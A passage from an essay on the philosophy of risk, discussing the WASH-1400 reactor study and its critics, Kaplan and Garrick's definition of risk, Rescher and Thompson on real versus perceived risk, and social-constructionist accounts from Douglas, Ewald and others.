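| Power works, cooling fails | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.01 | 0.00000998 | Melts |
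| Power fails | 0.001 × 0.002 | 0.000002 | Melts |

Adding the last two rows gives about 1 melt in 83,000 reactor-years, although nobody has ever seen a melt. This figure assumes that the grid and the diesels fail independently. If every storm that brings down the grid also floods the diesels, the probability of losing alternating current rises from 0.001 to 0.02 and the frequency of melts to about 1 in 32,000 reactor-years, even though each part is as reliable as before. Rasmussen's team called such linked failures "common mode failures" and considered them the most uncertain area of the study.

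For a real reactor, the team put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year. With 100 reactors running, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. They thought the most likely melt would kill nobody, and that an accident killing 1,000 people or more was about as improbable as a meteorite doing the same in an American city. They gave their accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, which puts the yearly probability of a melt in one reactor between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000.

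After a long controversy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a panel under the physicist H. W. Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain only that its error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated", but could not say by how much. Some of the study's faults, such as its inadequate treatment of failures with a common cause, made reactors look too safe, while others, such as leaving out the operators' ability to improvise during an accident, made them look too dangerous. The panel also pointed out that no tree can be mathematically complete, so an analyst can only try to show that whatever she has left out contributes little.

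The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded that it did not regard the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk as reliable, according to a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International. The study's method remained in use, partly because of the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, where a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk, and the Lewis panel had complained that regulators were neglecting them.

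### How expected harm became "objective risk"

Rasmussen's team needed a common measure to compare reactors with cars, fires and dams. Their technical definition of risk was expected harm per year, using the frequency of an event in place of its probability. In 1971, for example, Americans had about 15 million car accidents, of which one in 300 was fatal. The risk was therefore 50,000 deaths per year, or about 1 in 4,000 per person in a population of 200 million. By this definition, an accident that kills one person every year and one that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years carry the same risk. Rasmussen's team knew that the public minds the large accident more, but they discussed this under the heading of attitudes toward risk. They suggested that people may treat a large accident as likely merely because it is possible.

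This approach treated public disagreement with the calculation as a fact about the public rather than about the risk. According to *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, psychologists and others who studied "risk perception" asked people how severe various dangers were, called the answers "subjective risk", and compared them with the calculated expected harm, which they called "objective risk".

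The word "objective" has some justification for car accidents, because anyone can count the deaths. But a death rate still depends on whom we count. In 1967 about 1 in 10,000 Americans died in a fall. The rate was 7.5 in 10,000 among people aged 65 and over and about 0.3 in 10,000 among younger people. Rasmussen's team noted that the overall figure was wrong for both groups.

Analysts had no core melts to count. Lewis and colleagues wrote that an analyst in this position has to rely on simplified models, engineering opinion and, "in the last resort, subjective judgments". Comparing the "objective" risk of a melt with the public's "subjective" one therefore meant comparing two sets of judgements. The engineers' estimates were still judgements rather than measurements, though there was good reason to trust them more, because the engineers had used far more data and taken far more care.

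### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two consultants who worked on nuclear safety, wanted a definition that was open about this. Kaplan and Garrick defined the risk of a course of action as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each possible accident gives a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set:

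R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}

If we put the scenarios in order of damage and add up their probabilities starting from the worst, we get a curve that shows the probability of at least a given amount of damage. Kaplan and Garrick thought the curves in WASH-1400 were the best-known examples. For a single reactor, Rasmussen's team had calculated a probability of 1 in 3 million per year of an accident that killed at least 10 people, 1 in 10 million for at least 100 and 1 in 100 million for at least 1,000. Kaplan and Garrick took the risk to be the whole curve rather than its average, the expected harm.

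Critics of WASH-1400 had worried about accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding these to the list as a single entry, "other", and giving it a probability too. We always know at least that no such accident has happened yet, since otherwise it would have its own entry. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much this should change the probability. Suppose an analyst has a credence of 0.5 that unlisted accidents happen once in 1,000 reactor-years, and 0.5 that they happen once in 100,000. Then 1,000 reactor-years pass without one. The probability of this is about 0.37 if the higher rate is correct and 0.99 if the lower one is, so her credence in the higher rate falls to 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.99), or about 0.27. A colleague who started at 0.9 would still be at 0.77. Both credences fall, but after 1,000 reactor-years they still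 depend heavily on where they started.

Whenever analysts presented a risk curve, somebody would ask how confident they were in it. The question seemed to make no sense, because the curve already expressed their confidence. Kaplan and Garrick answered it by separating frequency from probability. A frequency is how often something would happen if we could repeat a course of action many times, such as by running the same plant for millions of years. They used "probability" to mean credence, and we can have credences about frequencies. Their fuller definition replaces each probability with a probability distribution over possible frequencies.

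The width of the error bounds therefore affects how probable an analyst should think a melt is. If she divides her credence equally between a melt frequency five times the WASH-1400 figure and one that is a fifth of it, her credence in a melt this year is the average, 2.6 times 1 in 20,000, or about 1 in 7,700. If she replaces the factor of five with a factor of 50, her credence rises to about 1 in 800. So an analyst who agrees with the Lewis panel that the bounds are much too narrow should usually also think a melt more probable, unless she lowers the middle of the range.

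### The snake in the mailbox

Kaplan and Garrick argued that risk is relative to the observer because it depends on what the observer knows. They cited a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether it was a risk to put his hand in, the man would have said "Of course not," but anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the phrase "perceived risk" because it suggests that there is also an "absolute risk" that exists whether or not anyone perceives it. They wrote that whenever people tried to specify this absolute risk, it turned out to be somebody else's perceived risk.

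This is persuasive about reactors, where the "objective" figure was the assessment of Rasmussen's team, but less so about the mailbox. Most people would say that the man was in danger and did not know it. Kaplan and Garrick could reply that they distinguish a risk from a hazard, a source of danger that simply exists. On this view the snake is a real hazard, and only the likelihood of a bite is relative to an observer. But a hand in a mailbox with a rattlesnake seems likely to get bitten because of how rattlesnakes behave, whatever anyone knows about the mailbox.

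Another of their examples does not fit well with this one. They wrote that awareness reduces risk, because a hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to us if we know about it. That is true in the sense that drivers who know about the hole will have fewer accidents. But relative to a driver who does not know about the hole, the risk is close to zero, and it rises when he learns about it. We can say that the warning made him safer only if we judge his earlier situation from the standpoint of someone who already knew about the hole.

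### Would reassurance make people safer?

If the risk to the man depends on what he believes, it seems we could reduce it by telling him that his mailbox is safe. An electricity company could likewise make its reactor safer by advertising. Suppose people living nearby estimate the probability of a meltdown at 1 in 100 per year, and soothing advertisements lower their estimate to 1 in 100,000. Relative to them, the risk has fallen a thousandfold, although nobody has touched the reactor. If they then throw away their evacuation instructions, they are worse off than before.

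A subjectivist can answer by asking who is supposed to think that the man is safer. A subjectivist who knows about the snake might have a credence of 0.9 that it will bite him if we reassure him, and of 0.01 if we warn him. She can then say that reassuring him is dangerous, using only her own credences. The objection works against people who measure each person's risk by that person's own credence and also count the person as safer whenever that credence falls. A subjectivist need not do both. But she can't say that the man was wrong about the risk, only that he was wrong about what was in the mailbox and that her credence in a bite was much higher than his.

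Kaplan and Garrick could answer differently. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they held that two rational people with exactly the same information must arrive at the same probabilities, and in this sense they were willing to call their fuller definition of risk "absolute" and "objective". Ramsey and de Finetti had allowed consistent people with the same evidence to disagree. Kaplan and Garrick's probabilities are therefore closer to evidential probabilities than to ordinary credences. If the advertisements contain no evidence, the residents have no reason to change their minds, and the risk relative to their information stays the same.

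This reply deals with soothing advertisements but not with secrecy. If the company hides a report about a cracked pipe, the residents' information still supports a low figure. We could instead use the information of the best-informed person, here the company's inspector. But if the rattlesnake had crawled into the mailbox unseen, even the best-informed person would have had no reason to expect a bite. We could include every fact that someone could have discovered, but the more facts we include, the closer the probability is likely to come to 0 or 1. The reply needs a stopping point between what people know and everything there is to know, and Kaplan and Garrick did not provide one.

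A subjectivist can also criticise the residents by checking their forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. (Kaplan and Garrick used "calibrate" differently, for fixing what a number such as 0.632 means by comparing it with a lottery.) Lewis and colleagues defended subjective probabilities with the example of horse racing. The final odds on a race express the opinions of handicappers and, to some extent, the betting public, and over many races they agree remarkably well with the results. If a rumour improved a horse's odds without making it run faster, people who bet on the rumour would tend to lose money.

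A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much, since someone who gives every horse in a ten-horse race a 10% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated. Checking calibration also takes many outcomes. One hundred reactors running for ten years provide 1,000 reactor-years. If the true frequency of core melts is 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the probability of seeing none in that time is about 95%. At 1 in 4,000 it is 78%, and at 1 in 100,000 it is 99%. Ten years without a melt would therefore do little to show which figure was right. Rasmussen's team could check parts of the calculation, and they reported that their failure probabilities for whole systems closely matched experience where it had been measured. That gives some support to their core-melt figure, but deriving it from the system failure probabilities also requires assumptions about common causes and completeness, which the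 Lewis panel doubted.

### What the probabilities were about

The panel's verdict raised the question of what it would mean for such a figure to be correct. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the American television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Robert MacNeil asked Lewis whether the findings might be right even though there was no way to measure whether they were, and Lewis replied, "That's exactly right."

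A realist can easily explain this by saying that a meltdown has a true probability that nobody can measure. A subjectivist could say instead that a figure is wrong when the evidence does not support it. This fits much of the panel's work. The panel found poor data, mistaken statistics and neglected common causes, all of which a reviewer can find without knowing the correct figure. The subjectivist view also explains how the panel could be sure that the range was too narrow without knowing whether its middle was too high or too low.

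Alternatively, a figure could be wrong because it differs from the frequency with which melts would actually occur. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition supports this reading, because it includes frequencies, which they called objective and measurable even when the experiment is only imaginary. A realist can say that this frequency was the absolute risk, and that the spread of probability over it describes our ignorance. Kaplan and Garrick could answer that nobody will run one plant for millions of years with the same pipes and the same staff, so the frequency is not a fact about any actual reactor. De Finetti would have welcomed that answer, but accepting it makes it harder to say what an analyst is uncertain about when she spreads her credence over possible frequencies.

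The disagreement affected how analysts should handle inadequate data. In 1978 the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis published an article on "the subjectivistic viewpoint" in *Nuclear Safety*, and Kaplan and Garrick cited it alongside de Finetti for the foundations of their approach. They described probability as the science of handling the lack of data, and wrote that when the data are insufficient there is nothing else to use. The Lewis panel was more cautious. It accepted subjective probabilities from people with enough technical expertise, but where the data were inadequate, it wanted analysts to state the limits of their knowledge and feel no pressure to quantify what they could not, except by giving bounds. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that trees could ever give a high level of confidence that the probability of a melt was well below the limit set by experience.

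Regulators continued to use the method while this remained unsettled. In April 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft successor to WASH-1400, covering five plants, and then asked for a peer review. Analysts also continued to write as though there were a true figure to find. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the WASH-1400 results were most likely too high by a factor of 12 and their error bars too small by a factor of 13. The company had no measured frequency of melts either, so it was comparing the results with another assessment rather than with the real risk, as Kaplan and Garrick would have expected.

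## Running a risk without knowing it: Rescher and Thompson, 1983 to 1996

Most people would say that the man with a rattlesnake in his mailbox was in danger before he knew it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher's distinction between taking a risk and running one fits this judgement. He drew it in *Risk* (1983), a book about what risk is and what part people's values play in assessing it. *The Cognitive Status of Risk* (Valverde, 1991) explains that people take a risk when they mindfully choose a course of action, and run a risk when the risk exists, even if they don't know about it.

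If people can run risks they have never heard of, risk does not depend on the awareness of the person exposed to it. It might still depend on what somebody else knows, so this does not establish realism.

### The sleeper above the gas leak

Suppose a tenant is asleep in a flat above a shop. At midnight a joint in the shop's gas pipe cracks, and nobody notices. From 1 a.m. to 4 a.m. the mixture of gas and air in the shop is explosive. A freezer switches itself on four times an hour, and each time there is a 1 in 100 probability that it makes a spark and ignites the gas. If the 12 starts are independent, the probability of an explosion is

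1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11

The tenant runs a risk all night but does not take one, because he has made no choice about the gas. If he smelled it and went back to sleep, he would also be taking a risk. A woman in another street wrongly believes her kitchen is full of gas and goes to bed anyway. She thinks she is taking a risk, but she runs none from gas.

The crack, the gas and the freezer are facts about the building. The explosion would be bad because the tenant would lose his life. If the flat were empty and the building were about to be demolished, the same explosion might harm nobody. The everyday use of *risk* depends on people's interests in the same way. In an example from *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, a tourist talks about the "risk" of rain, while a farmer whose crops need water calls the same rain a chance.

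However, a risk can depend on someone's interests without depending on anyone's opinion of the risk. The tenant is not thinking about his life while he sleeps, but he would still lose it. The tourist's case is closer to a matter of opinion. If she decides she likes walking in the rain, the risk to her holiday disappears without any change in the weather. Even then, it disappears because her wishes have changed, not because she has revised her estimate of the risk.

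It is harder to say whether the probability is a feature of the world or of our knowledge. The 11% came from a description of the gas and the freezer, and nobody in the story has calculated it. Someone who knew only that the tenant lived above a shop would give a far lower figure. An electrician who had seen that the freezer's contacts were worn might put the probability of a spark at 1 in 10 per start, which raises the probability of an explosion to about 72%. If the physics of the freezer is deterministic, a complete description would give a probability of 0 or 1. So we can agree that the tenant is running a risk without agreeing on its probability.

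### Whether a risk has a single size

Rescher returned to the question of size in *Risk Theory* (2021, copyright 2022). According to the publisher's summary, he held that several features of a chancy situation can be measured, including the possible outcomes, the overall expectation, the threat and even luck, but that risk itself cannot be measured as a single quantity. He thought risk has several different components, and that people have to assess it by judgement and in context.

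Suppose a gas company learns of two leaks and can send a crew to only one tonight. The first has a 10% probability of killing one person. The second, under a theatre, has a 0.1% probability of killing 100. The expected harm is 0.1 deaths in both cases, but for Rescher the company still has to judge which leak is the greater risk.

Even a comparison of numbers can depend on the choice of unit. Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk and Uncertainty* that flying might be riskier than driving per hour but less risky per mile. Both comparisons could rest on the same accident records.

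Rescher's later view is compatible with running a risk unknowingly. Health also has many sides and no single measure, yet people can be ill without knowing it. But his view creates a difficulty for realism's other claim, that the size of a risk doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. If there is no single correct way to combine the components of risk, ranking the two leaks takes judgement as well as facts about gas. Still, not every ranking depends on judgement. A leak that is both more likely to explode and certain to kill more people if it does is the greater risk on any sensible weighting, other things being equal.

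### Thompson and the two-step practice

In 1986 the philosopher Paul Thompson offered definitions, quoted by Valverde, that seem to suit a realist. Real risk is the combination of chance and negative consequence that exists in the world. Observed risk is that combination as measured with a theoretical model, and perceived risk is an estimate of the real risk made without such a model.

Suppose the real risk of an explosion is 11%, an inspector's model gives 4%, and the tenant assumes zero. Thompson would call the inspector's error of 7 percentage points "erroneous analysis" and the tenant's error of 11 points "erroneous judgment". Both calculations need a figure for the real risk, which the inspector can get only from another model.

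These definitions fit a common practice in risk management, in which experts first measure a risk as objectively as they can and other people then decide, subjectively, whether it is acceptable. Thompson (1990) questioned the philosophical foundations of this practice in *Risk Objectivism and Risk Subjectivism: When Are Risks Real?* According to Valverde, Thompson argued that the two usual accounts of what the experts are measuring are both inadequate.

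On the first account, a risk is a matter of how often something happens. But repeated trials may be costly or impossible, and the records we have may not be representative. Thompson added that much of our concern about risk involves events to which we cannot assign a meaningful frequency.

On the second account, the size of a risk is someone's degree of confidence that the event will happen. This gives a figure for any event, but Thompson complained that the estimate "can never be wrong". Suppose the tenant goes to bed with a credence of one in a million that his building will explode that night, and in the morning he learns about the leak. He will probably say he was wrong about how much danger he was in, but a strict subjectivist cannot agree, just as she could not in the case of the man and his mailbox.

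If both objections are right, the experts' step is less secure than the two-step practice assumes. Experts often lack the frequencies that would make their figure objective. They can always use degrees of belief instead, but then they have nothing to be right or wrong about, and it is hard to see why their figure should count as the objective part of the process and the public's attitude as the subjective part.

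Thompson also considered what he called the causal answer, which he thought any competent adult could understand. On this answer, a risk is real when "there is sufficient reason to suspect the presence of a causal sequence" leading to an unwanted event. This works well for a smell of gas or a crack in a dam, but less well for the sleeping tenant, because nobody has any reason to suspect a leak. Taken literally, the causal answer implies that his risk becomes real only when somebody smells the gas. Yet Thompson himself wrote that people speak of real risk partly to describe risks that we run without knowing it, and perhaps could not have known about. We could count the crack itself as a sufficient reason, even if nobody has found it, but then whether the risk is real depends only on the causal sequence, and the words about suspicion add nothing.

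### Valverde's reply and Thompson's answer

L. James Valverde, a researcher in technology policy, read Thompson as a realist and thought realism was his mistake. He argued that anyone who posits real risk in effect affirms that certain knowledge is possible, because there must then be exact values for analysts to aim at. He also asked how analysts could ever tell how close they had come to these values. Valverde preferred to treat every claim about risk as provisional. We may accept it, reject it or suspend judgement, and new evidence can always change our position.

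The argument about certainty does not seem right. A hill has a height even if every survey of it is slightly off, and someone can believe this without thinking that a perfect survey is possible. Valverde's caution is also easier to understand if analysts have something to be mistaken about. He also claimed that the idea of a right or wrong estimate presupposes a deterministic world. But a radium atom's chance of decaying within a year can have an exact value, and someone can estimate it badly, even if nothing determines when the atom will decay.

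Valverde's question about how analysts would know is harder for a realist to answer. The Lewis panel faced the same difficulty when it could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Valverde still allowed that real risk might be useful as an ideal that analysts try to approach but never reach.

Valverde revised the causal answer by adding probability. He held that a risk is real when there is sufficient reason to believe that a causal sequence exists that could, "with high probability", produce an unwanted event. He argued that causes do not always produce their effects, and that a cause which always does is a special case where the probability is 1. That is a reasonable account of causes, but requiring a high probability creates a problem. Rasmussen's team had estimated that a given reactor had a 1 in 20,000 probability of melting in a year, and nobody thought that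 made the risk unreal. Valverde wrote that a risk becomes "more real and present" as its probability rises, which confuses the size of a risk with its existence.

Valverde also thought that Thompson had made too much of the division between frequencies and degrees of belief. Statisticians call the two camps frequentists and Bayesians. Valverde gave three reasons why the dispute between them matters less to risk analysis than people suppose:

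- The two camps agree more than they admit. Most Bayesians, he wrote, accept that they are trying to estimate objective probabilities from frequency data, and they use prior beliefs to improve the estimates.
- Both approaches have been successful, so neither is likely to disappear, and some compromise is the probable result.
- An analyst can treat them as tools and choose whichever suits the problem.

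Valverde concluded that we should value probability theory less for the numbers it produces than for the structure it gives our reasoning. An inspector who traces the causal chain from the cracked joint to the build-up of gas and then to the freezer can see that opening the shop's windows will break it, whatever she thinks probability is. But her reasoning begins when she finds the crack, so it doesn't help us decide what was true of the tenant before she arrived. His first reason also fits badly with his attack on realism. If Bayesians are trying to estimate objective probabilities, there seem to be values for them to aim at.

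Thompson (1992), in *Reply to Valverde*, answered that anchoring judgements about risk in a probabilistic framework does not go far enough in rejecting the prevailing idea of "real risk". So each thought the other was still too attached to that idea. The passages that Valverde read as realist are compatible with Thompson's answer, because neither required him to believe in real risk. In one, he said what would be appropriate "to the extent that" risk analysis is committed to a world independent of our attempts to know it. In the other, he explained why people posit real risk.

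### From probabilists to contextualists

By 1996 Thompson was asking how experts could disagree so deeply about risk while using the same word. Thompson and Dean borrowed a distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people can share the concept of justice but hold rival conceptions of it. They thought the same was true of risk, so more careful definitions would not end the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites linguistic evidence that technical definitions of "risk" have had virtually no effect on how non-specialists use the word, which gives their view some support.

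Thompson and Dean placed the rival conceptions on a scale from probabilist to contextualist. For a pure probabilist, probability is the only essential feature of risk. Whether people chose a risk or are familiar with it may strongly affect how they feel about it, but is no more essential to risk than colour is to being an eye. A pure contextualist gives probability the same standing as features such as choice and familiarity. On this view, no single feature makes something a risk, just as no single feature makes something a game, though many games have opponents, rules or time limits.

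Few people, if any, hold either extreme view. Thompson and Dean's examples fall between the two, and we can apply each one to the tenant.

| Position | Example | A question it raises about the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Strong probabilist | Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple traced disputes over risk to different beliefs about probabilities or about the value of outcomes | How probable is an explosion, and how much harm would it do? |
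| Weak probabilist | Kristin Shrader-Frechette kept probability at the centre, but held that values affect how analysts estimate it | Did the analysts count all households, or only those above shops? |
| Weak contextualist | Carl Cranor showed that scientists and courts need different standards of proof | How much evidence does the tenant need in order to sue? |
| Strong contextualist | Alonzo Plough and Sheldon Krimsky found that people may talk about risk to express a loss of control | Did the tenant have any say over the gas pipe? |

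The choice of conception has practical effects. For a strong probabilist, assessing a risk means finding facts and evaluating it means deciding what to do with them, which is the two-step practice that Thompson had questioned. Thompson and Dean remark that this practice comes naturally to analysts whose employers have already decided which harms they should study. A contextualist thinks that choosing the harms is part of the assessment. Some legal cases may first have to settle whether the person exposed to a risk accepted it voluntarily. A probability may be unnecessary if he did, and largely irrelevant if somebody forced the risk on him.

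On some conceptions, the sleeping tenant runs no risk. Thompson and Dean imagine people who think of risks as intentional actions and distinguish them from familiar hazards and freak accidents. These people would say that the tenant faced a hazard. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann made a similar distinction, which Gottschalk-Mazouz illustrates with an umbrella. Before umbrellas existed, a person who had to go out was in danger of getting wet. Once people could choose whether to carry one, getting wet became a risk. Gottschalk-Mazouz doubts that ordinary language supports this distinction, since we talk about the risk of a fatal meteor strike, and nobody would say that "the danger is 0.01 per year".

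Someone's position on the scale doesn't determine whether he is a realist. Kaplan and Garrick made probability central to risk but denied that absolute risk exists. A contextualist can hold that the landlord's silence about a crack he knew of is as much a fact as the crack itself. Thompson and Dean say that the disagreement between probabilists and contextualists doesn't simply repeat the one over whether risk is purely objective or purely subjective.

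### How far the sleeper supports realism

Suppose the gas clears by morning without exploding, and an engineer tells the tenant what happened. The tenant says, "I was in danger all night." If we accept this, the risk to a person cannot simply be that person's own credence that the harm will occur, because the tenant's credence in an explosion was only one in a million. It also follows that a risk can exist before anyone assesses it.

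But an account that makes risk relative to evidence can also explain the tenant's remark. The 11% is the probability of an explosion given the facts about the pipe and the freezer. Everyone who hears the story knows these facts, although nobody in the building did. A follower of Keynes could say that the evidence of a crack and a faulty freezer would have supported the 11% figure even if nobody had ever discovered the leak.

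The evidence "he lives above a shop" supports a tiny figure just as well, so we need a reason to call 11% the risk he ran. The obvious one is that there really was a leak. That helps the realist, because we chose the evidence by appealing to a fact about the building. But the worn contacts were also a fact about the building, and including them would raise the figure to 72%. Both a realist who wants a single number and someone who ties risk to evidence have to explain which facts to include.

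The tenant's survival raises a similar problem. By morning his evidence includes the fact that the building did not explode, and on that evidence the probability of an explosion is zero. To say that he ran an 11% risk, he has to use what he has learned about the leak but ignore the outcome. Lewis's theory easily justifies this, because chances are relative to a time, and at 1 a.m. the outcome was still in the future. But the theory gives a chance between 0 and 1 only if the outcome was not already determined. An evidence-based account works whether or not it was, but needs a separate reason for leaving out the outcome.

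Considering what would have made the tenant safer gives better support for realism. Suppose workers digging up the road had shut off the gas at half past twelve for an unrelated reason, before enough had escaped to explode. Nobody's credence about the leak would have changed, but the tenant would have been out of danger. Persson (2003), in *Objektiva risker?*, argues that a useful understanding of risk has to cover society's efforts to change its risks as well as individuals' perceptions of them, and that the first step is to accept that the object side of a risk is real. In the tenant's case that side includes the crack, the gas and the freezer, and shutting off the gas would have changed what they could do to him. But nobody could have learned from this whether the risk he escaped was 11% or 72%.

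## The claim that risk is socially constructed, 1982 to 2012

A tenant living above a gas leak is in danger even if nobody is worried about him. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why people worry about some dangers and ignore others. They argued that the size of a danger only partly explains the attention it gets, because people also use dangers to defend their social order and to blame those they distrust. They called risk a "collective construct", and many later writers said that risk is socially constructed.

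### How societies select dangers

Some of the evidence came from African societies. The Lele of Zaire, an example Shrader-Frechette (1991) discusses in *Risk and Rationality*, were much more likely to get leprosy or ulcers than to be struck by lightning, but they worried about lightning. The Hima believed that cattle would die if women came near them. Thompson and Dean explain that for Douglas and Wildavsky there is little point in arguing with the Hima about probabilities. The belief helps to organise Hima society but does not identify a real threat to cattle.

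These examples support claims of different strength. The Lele picked a real danger, since lightning does kill people, but neglected more likely ones. The Hima feared something that was not dangerous. The belief did not create the risk in either case. Hima cattle were no more likely to die when a woman walked past, however firmly everyone believed they were.

Douglas and Wildavsky thought that Americans chose their dangers in much the same way. They said people at the "center", in business and government, worried about different things from people at the "border", such as environmentalists, whom they compared to religious sects obsessed with purity. Shrader-Frechette doubted this because American environmentalists tended to be white, middle-aged professionals, who do not seem very far from power. She also cited work by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues, who found that scientists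 and non-scientists roughly agreed about how safe nuclear reactors were but disagreed sharply about whether the benefits were worth the risk.

Even if Douglas and Wildavsky were right about environmentalists, the dangers could still be real. Environmentalists expected asbestos to kill 400,000 American workers. If one group had taken up the issue only because it hated the manufacturers, the fibres would still have killed workers at the same rate. Shrader-Frechette pointed out that showing where a belief came from is not enough to show that it is unjustified. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming otherwise the genetic fallacy.

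### Insurance and "no risk in reality"

The French philosopher François Ewald made what sounds like a much stronger claim, that "there is no risk in reality". He added that anything can be a risk, because "it all depends on how one analyses the danger". He was writing about the practice of insurers, in his essay *Insurance and Risk* in Burchell, Gordon and Miller's *The Foucault Effect* (1991).

Ewald drew on the first industrial statistics, which came from mines in the mid-nineteenth century. A given mine had about the same proportion of accidents every year, even as the size and membership of its workforce changed. Nobody could tell who would get hurt, but anyone with the figures could predict how many would. A court dealing with an accident looked for somebody at fault, whereas an insurer could treat accidents as a regular cost of mining and ask how to share it.

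Suppose a mine employs 1,000 people and has 20 serious accidents a year, and an insurer promises £1,000 to each victim. If the insurer treats all the workers as one group, each has a 2% risk and pays £20 a year. The insurer then divides them into two groups, although nothing in the mine has changed. The 400 who dig at the coal face have 16 of the accidents, and the 600 who work on the surface have the other 4. A face worker now has a 4% risk and pays £40, while a surface worker has a risk of about 0.7% and pays £6.67.

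Ewald wrote that, strictly speaking, there is no such thing as an individual risk. A risk belongs to a population, even though each accident happens to one person, and insurers create that population by choosing whom to group together. Because a hand or a leg has no natural price, insurers also decide what its loss is worth and draw up a table of payments in advance. Ewald thought the payments were arbitrary in relation to the injuries, though not necessarily unjust.

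But the insurers did not choose the 20 accidents. Ewald wrote that the steadiness of the figures "strikingly manifests the objective nature of risk", a few pages after denying that there was any risk in reality. The two statements are compatible if the denial uses "risk" to mean what insurers deal in, which is a group with a rate and a price. In that sense there were no risks or premiums before there were insurers, although miners were already getting hurt.

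### Real danger and constructed risk

Judith Bradbury's 1989 definition covered more than insurance. She described the cultural view as holding that risk is "a socially constructed attribute" and not a physical thing that exists "independently of the humans who assess and experience its effects". The last phrase combines two different kinds of dependence, one on people who assess the risk and one on people who experience its effects. The sleeping tenant's risk needed a potential victim but not an assessor, so only the claim that risk depends on assessors threatens realism.

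The philosopher Niklas Möller considered Bradbury's view radical. Taken literally, it implies that the risk of climbing K2, or of driving through New York City at 150 km/h, depends on how people assess these activities and not on physical facts about ice or speed.

In 1999 the psychologist Paul Slovic wrote that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". This resembles Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between a hazard and a risk, but Slovic gave a different reason. He called risk assessment "inherently subjective" because it mixes science with judgement and with psychological, cultural and political influences. That is a good reason for calling the assessment subjective, but Möller could not see why it should make the risk itself unreal. He also asked why danger should be different, since what counts as a danger seems just as closely connected to human affairs.

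Others in the same tradition claimed less. Lee Clarke and James Short wrote in 1993 that objects might be dangerous "in some objective sense". They thought the main task was to explain how people set apart the things they treat as dangerous.

### Shrader-Frechette's middle position

Shrader-Frechette looked for a position between two extremes. She described the engineers Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple as "naive positivists", who believed that experts could estimate risks without making any value judgements. She described Douglas and Wildavsky as "cultural relativists", who believed that no evaluation of a risk was better than any other. She argued against the relativists that "constructs don't kill people", whereas faulty reactors do. She also gave examples of people learning that they had been wrong, such as the American shoe shops that used X-rays in the 1950s to check the fit of new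 shoes and stopped after studies showed that the radiation was harmful. If every view of a risk were equally good, the shops would have had no better reason to stop using X-rays than to start.

Shrader-Frechette called her own view scientific proceduralism. On this view, evaluating a risk always involves values, but the evaluation can still be more or less objective. A good evaluation survives criticism from both scientists and the people exposed to the risk. It changes when researchers discover new facts about the probabilities, and it helps to predict the hazards and how people will respond to them. She also denied that constructed things are arbitrary, since people construct promises and contracts, for example, but still have to keep them.

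We can use these standards to compare evaluations, but not to determine what a probability is. A subjectivist could accept all of them, since she too can revise her credences in response to evidence and criticism.

Thompson and Dean complained that Shrader-Frechette had misread both sides. Starr did give values a role, since he had made his reputation with an article that used the difference between voluntary and involuntary risks to explain why people accept some technologies more readily than others. Douglas and Wildavsky, they argued, held that what people say about risk reflects the structure of their society at least as much as it reflects the world, but did not deny that there are facts about risk or think that statistical probabilities vary from one culture to another.

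Shrader-Frechette's complaint that Starr kept values out of the estimate of a risk seems only partly fair. Starr's article did treat voluntariness as affecting whether people accepted a risk, not how large it was.

Thompson and Dean have a better case on Douglas and Wildavsky. Shrader-Frechette repeatedly quoted the pair's remark that "any form of life can be justified", and at one point added in square brackets that this includes "risk behavior and attitudes". Without her addition, the remark may mean only that a society built on markets is no better or worse than one built on small sects, which has no bearing on the death rate from asbestos. But the book was easy to misread. As Shrader-Frechette noted, Douglas and Wildavsky insisted that there was "nothing relativistic" in it within two pages of saying that nobody could call one position better than another. Even Thompson and Dean found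 it "terse and often obscure".

Thompson and Dean were convinced that most constructivists had not thought about what their claims implied about knowledge and reality. They thought many overstated their position to stress how much social context affects which risks people discuss.

### Three meanings of "constructed"

In 2012, Möller set out three things people might mean by calling something socially constructed. Möller also argued that risk is a value-laden concept.

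- Money needs a social system in order to exist. A piece of paper is money only because of the role it plays in such a system. If the system disappeared, the paper would still be there but would no longer be money.
- A social category changes the people it classifies. Möller's example is the category "woman". Women existed before anyone had a concept of them, but classifying someone as a woman affects how others treat her and how she thinks of herself.
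- A quark needs society only for its concept. Two physicists came up with the idea independently in 1964, and neither could have done so without centuries of earlier science. But quarks themselves had existed long before that.

The constructivists' claims support different comparisons.

| Claim | What is social, if the claim is right | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Wildavsky: societies select the dangers they worry about | Attention and blame | A quark, or a social category if the worry changes what people do |
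| Ewald: there is no risk in reality | The insurer's groups, rates and prices | Money |
| Bradbury: risk does not exist independently of the people who assess it | The risk itself | Money |
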